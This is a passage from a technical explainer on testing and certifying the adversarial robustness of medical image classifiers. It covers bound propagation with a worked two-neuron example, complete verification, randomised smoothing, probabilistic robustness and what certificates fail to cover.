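The more often fragile models pass an attack test, the less a pass should raise confidence that a model is robust. Suppose half of all submitted models meet a robustness requirement, and all of those pass the test. If 40% of the models that don't meet the requirement also pass, a pass raises the probability that a model meets it from 50% to 71%. If better attacks cut that 40% to 5%, a pass raises the probability to 95%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for diagnostic devices.

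The manufacturer can lower the rate of mistaken passes by using different kinds of attack and by giving outside testers the complete software and enough time. Access to the software greatly affects how much testing an outsider can do. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend making specific claims that someone else can test. Neither PGD nor AutoAttack can establish that "this device is robust to adversarial attack." The manufacturer of the pneumothorax device could instead say that the device flagged 174 of 200 diseased patients after the listed attacks, which had full access to the model and were limited to changes of at most one displayed grey level. If another tester later makes the device miss more cases within the same limits, that statement will still be accurate about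 the first test, but the device's pass will no longer be valid.

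## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

For small networks, software can sometimes prove that no change to a particular image within a stated budget alters the prediction. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. For full-size diagnostic models, available methods either take too long or certify only very small changes.

An attack test can only overestimate robust accuracy. Certificates can only underestimate it, because the software may fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact robust. Let c(x) be 1 if the software proves that the model classifies image x correctly after every allowed change, and 0 otherwise. With r(x) for the truth and s(x) for the result of an attack, as before,

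c(x) ≤ r(x) ≤ s(x), so certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The hypothetical pneumothorax device still flagged 174 of 200 diseased patients after the attacks. If a verifier proved that no allowed perturbation could change the result for 130 of them, the true robust sensitivity on these 200 patients would be between 65% and 87%, because the other 44 would be neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof method could raise the lower one. The two bounds apply to the same quantity only if both tests used the same system, norm and ε.

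### Bound propagation on two neurons

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take when the pixels vary within the budget. In interval bound propagation, the simplest form, a neuron's range is its original value plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the general formula.

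Take a model with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.8)

z = h₁ − h₂ − 1.1

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the model reports disease if the logit z is above 0. With ε = 0.1, the ranges are:

| Quantity | Original image | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| h₂ before ReLU | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| h₂ after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
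| z | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The lowest logit is below 0, so this method cannot prove that the model still detects the disease. At ε = 0.05, the lowest logit is 0.2, which is enough to prove it.

The failure at 0.1 is a false alarm. A value of −0.1 requires h₁ to be at its lowest, which needs x₁ = 0.5, and h₂ to be at its highest, which needs x₁ = 0.7. No image can have both values of x₁. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) shows that these errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the ranges can become useless in a deep network.

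Linear bounds reduce the problem by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. Between −0.3 and 0.3, ReLU(v) is never above the line (v + 0.3)/2. Replacing h₂ with that line gives z ≥ x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85, and the right-hand side is at least 0.1 everywhere within the budget. The model is therefore robust at ε = 0.1, although interval bounds could not prove it.

### Complete verification and its cost

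Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, h₂ can be zero or positive, and the model is linear in each case. The lowest logit is 0.2 when h₂ is zero and 0.3 when it is positive, so the exact minimum is 0.2.

Only neurons that can change between zero and positive within the budget need splitting, but each one can double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons can produce about a million cases, and 256 can produce about 10⁷⁷. A ResNet-50 has millions of ReLU outputs, and a larger ε means more of them need splitting. Verifiers use bounds that are quick to compute to discard many cases at once, but *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) still describes exact analysis as intractable for large networks.

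The share of images certified as robust can depend heavily on the verifier. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.15, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that one verifier certified 0% of images and two others certified 84%. The first averaged 26 minutes per image, and the other two averaged 144 and 318 minutes. At 144 minutes per image, verifying 200 X-rays would take 20 days, even if they were as small as the digit images.

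Developers can also train a network to have tighter bounds, as in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that this requires major changes to training and limits the choice of network design, so a manufacturer can't simply add it to a finished product.

### Proofs for medical models

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam applied two verifiers to small classifiers for pneumonia and skin disease. One network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, or about 117,000 weights, and the other had two convolutional layers. The images measured 28 by 28 pixels, 1/64 as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image. The L-infinity budgets ranged from 1/255 to 5/255, and separate tests brightened or darkened the whole image by up to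 5 or 10 grey levels.

Each verifier received the same 320 problems, all starting from correctly classified images. Marabou, which solves the network as a set of constraints, left 71 undecided within its limit of 120 seconds. The other tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. It proved 206 cases robust, found counterexamples in 111 and left 3 undecided. The true share of robust cases was therefore between 64.4% and 65.3%, a far narrower bracket than an attack alone could give. (A second tally in the same paper gives slightly different totals, so the decimals deserve little trust.)

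This is good evidence that verification works on very small medical networks, but weak evidence about products, since the skin classifiers were only 69% to 71% accurate on unaltered images and each setting used just 20 images. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam also found more failures under brightness shifts than under pixel budgets, but this comparison is hard to interpret. An L-infinity budget of 5/255 already allows a brightness shift of 5 levels, so a proof for that budget also covers the shift.

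Segmentation networks, which outline an organ instead of naming a disease, are harder still to verify because they label every pixel. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) calculated bounds on the output of a network that outlines kidneys in 3D scans. They report that changing under 3% of the voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels, could alter up to 20% of the output. Their method overestimates the range of possible outputs, so the true effect might be smaller.

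A certificate also applies only to the specific weights it was computed for. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks trained from different random seeds can differ widely in certified robustness, so a device would need new proofs after its classifier is retrained.

Some published "certificates" are not proofs. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) tries to certify how far a medical model's confidence can drift from its accuracy under L2 changes of up to 0.1. It estimates the largest possible change from the gradient at the original image, but the slope at one point does not limit the slope nearby. A model with misleading gradients could therefore get an excellent certificate for the same reason it survives PGD. In tests of vision transformers on data like the calibration data, the supposed limit failed in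 1% to 10% of the confidence ranges.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation, so it can certify much larger networks. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p is a lower confidence bound on the winning answer's share of the votes, and p is above one half, the vote cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

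R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, uses a more general formula that also includes the runner-up's share of the votes. It gives the same result if the runner-up receives all the remaining votes.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the winning class starts with a share p of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, its share after a shift of size d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, a shift of 0.16 could lower the share to no less than 74%. A shift of 0.32 could lower it to 50%, so the certified radius is 0.32.

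This certificate does not cover a change of one grey level in every pixel of a 224 by 224 image, which has an L2 norm of 0.88. Even if all 10,000 copies received the same answer, p would be 0.9993 at a 0.1% error rate, and the radius would be 0.80, still too small. Doubling σ to 0.5 would give a radius of 0.88 with a p of about 0.96, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of 128 grey levels.

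The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so a hospital would have to run the vote on every image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time this takes as the method's main weakness. Hussein's group measured 4 minutes 40 seconds per image for a version that first removes noise with an image generator, and 1.9 seconds for the certification step of their own version. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. An error rate of 0.1% per image would mean up to one false certificate per 1,000 images on average.

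If a model reports several findings, the software can take a separate vote on each. Pramana and colleagues also include randomised smoothing in their design for a medical vision-language model, but they measured their 84.45% score under PGD, so it is still an upper bound on robustness.

### What the noise costs

The noise added in randomized smoothing can hide signs of disease as well as the adversarial perturbation. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, note that strong noise makes images much harder to see, which keeps certified radii small on large images.

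In the faintest cases for the pneumothorax device, the lung's edge was a line 300 pixels long, 2 pixels wide and 6 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, more than ten times that contrast. A network can average along the line, but even the best possible detector, told the line's exact position, would misread about one noisy copy in eight if it missed real lines as often as it reported absent ones.

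Certification also has a stricter limit, which a better network cannot remove. An L2 budget large enough to change every pixel by one gray level also lets an attacker erase the pleural line that marks a pneumothorax. A certificate for that budget would therefore guarantee that the model still reports a pneumothorax after the line is erased, when the correct answer is "no finding".

Hussein and colleagues measured the cost on medical vision-language models, using 500 test images per dataset. They adapted each model to noise by adjusting the text prompt with 16 examples per class, and chose the best noise level for each radius:

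| Certified L2 radius | Tissue slides, no attack | Tissue slides, certified | COVID-19 X-rays, no attack | COVID-19 X-rays, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.2% | 78.2% | 66.8% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 75.6% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| 1.0 | 50.4% | 26.4% | – | – |
| 1.5 | 50.4% | 17.6% | – | – |

The X-ray task has two classes, so at a radius of 0.5 the model was close to guessing even without an attack. Certifying against a change of one grey level in every value of these colour images would need a radius of 1.52, just beyond the last row of the table. Some of the low accuracy is due to the models having little training for these tasks, but choosing more noise caused the fall from 81.2% to 50.4% on tissue slides.

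Hussein and colleagues report better figures for their full method, including 45.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 on tissue slides. But this method also adjusts the prompt to each test image. The usual proof assumes that the classifier stays the same when an attacker changes the image, so it does not clearly apply to this method.

### How often would random changes cause an error?

Most blurred or badly lit images in a hospital have nothing to do with an attacker. For these, a more useful measure is probabilistic robustness, the chance that the model is still right after a random change:

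PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from a stated distribution

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured this for two networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The figures are percentages:

| Network | Defocus | Motion blur | Colour saturation | Brighter or darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.03 | 40.20 | 77.03 | 62.84 and 76.83 |
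| ResNet-50 | 72.32 | 40.74 | 76.89 | 67.91 and 77.03 |

ResNet-18 was 90.68% accurate on unaltered images. A laboratory whose scanner sometimes blurs slides would learn more from the 40.20% result under blur than from a PGD score. But the study covers only one dataset, the result depends on the amount of blur tested, and its relevance depends on how often such blur occurs in practice. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) uses a wider range of faults, including metal streaks in CT, ghosting in MRI and stain variation in pathology, at five levels of severity.

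Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness is a more practical measure than worst-case robustness. This is true for estimating reliability, because blur from a scanner isn't chosen to cause a mistake, but an attacker searches for changes that will cause one. The linear model from the PGD section, which random one-level changes hardly affected, would have a probabilistic robustness of almost 100% and still fail against a crafted change of the same size.

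The same limit applies to some results that researchers call verification. For lung X-ray segmentation, Tumlin and colleagues replace exact analysis with a statistical guarantee from random samples. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes such a test, in which 1% or 6% of an X-ray's pixels could get darker. Sampling makes it practical to analyze large networks, but a guarantee about most sampled changes doesn't rule out the rare one that an attacker would look for.

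### What no certificate covers

A certificate covers only changes within its own norm and budget. The one in *FocusBranch* (2026) covers changes to a limited number of pixels, so it doesn't protect against changing every pixel by one intensity level. An L-infinity certificate at 1/255 covers that attack but not larger changes to a few pixels, and neither certificate covers a rotated X-ray.

A certificate also does not show that the model's answer is right. If the model misses a pneumothorax, a certificate can prove that the model will still miss it after any small change to the image. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always returns the same class, which would receive a certificate for every image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on test sets by counting only correct answers, but in a clinic nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

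An attacked image can also receive a certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that alters an image beyond the certified norm bound while keeping it similar to the original, so that the model gives it a wrong label and a valid-looking certificate. A hospital that treated the certificate as a sign that the image was untouched would trust the wrong label.

Finally, most certificates cover only changes to the network's input. If the device's software doubles the contrast before classification, a one-level change in the stored X-ray becomes a two-level change, and a proof for one level no longer applies. A manufacturer can sometimes include such a step in the proof. For one benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), researchers wrote a smooth brightness distortion as an extra layer in front of a CIFAR-10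 network, so the verifier could analyse both together. Noise reduction and resizing would need similar treatment, or a separate proof of how much they can enlarge a change.
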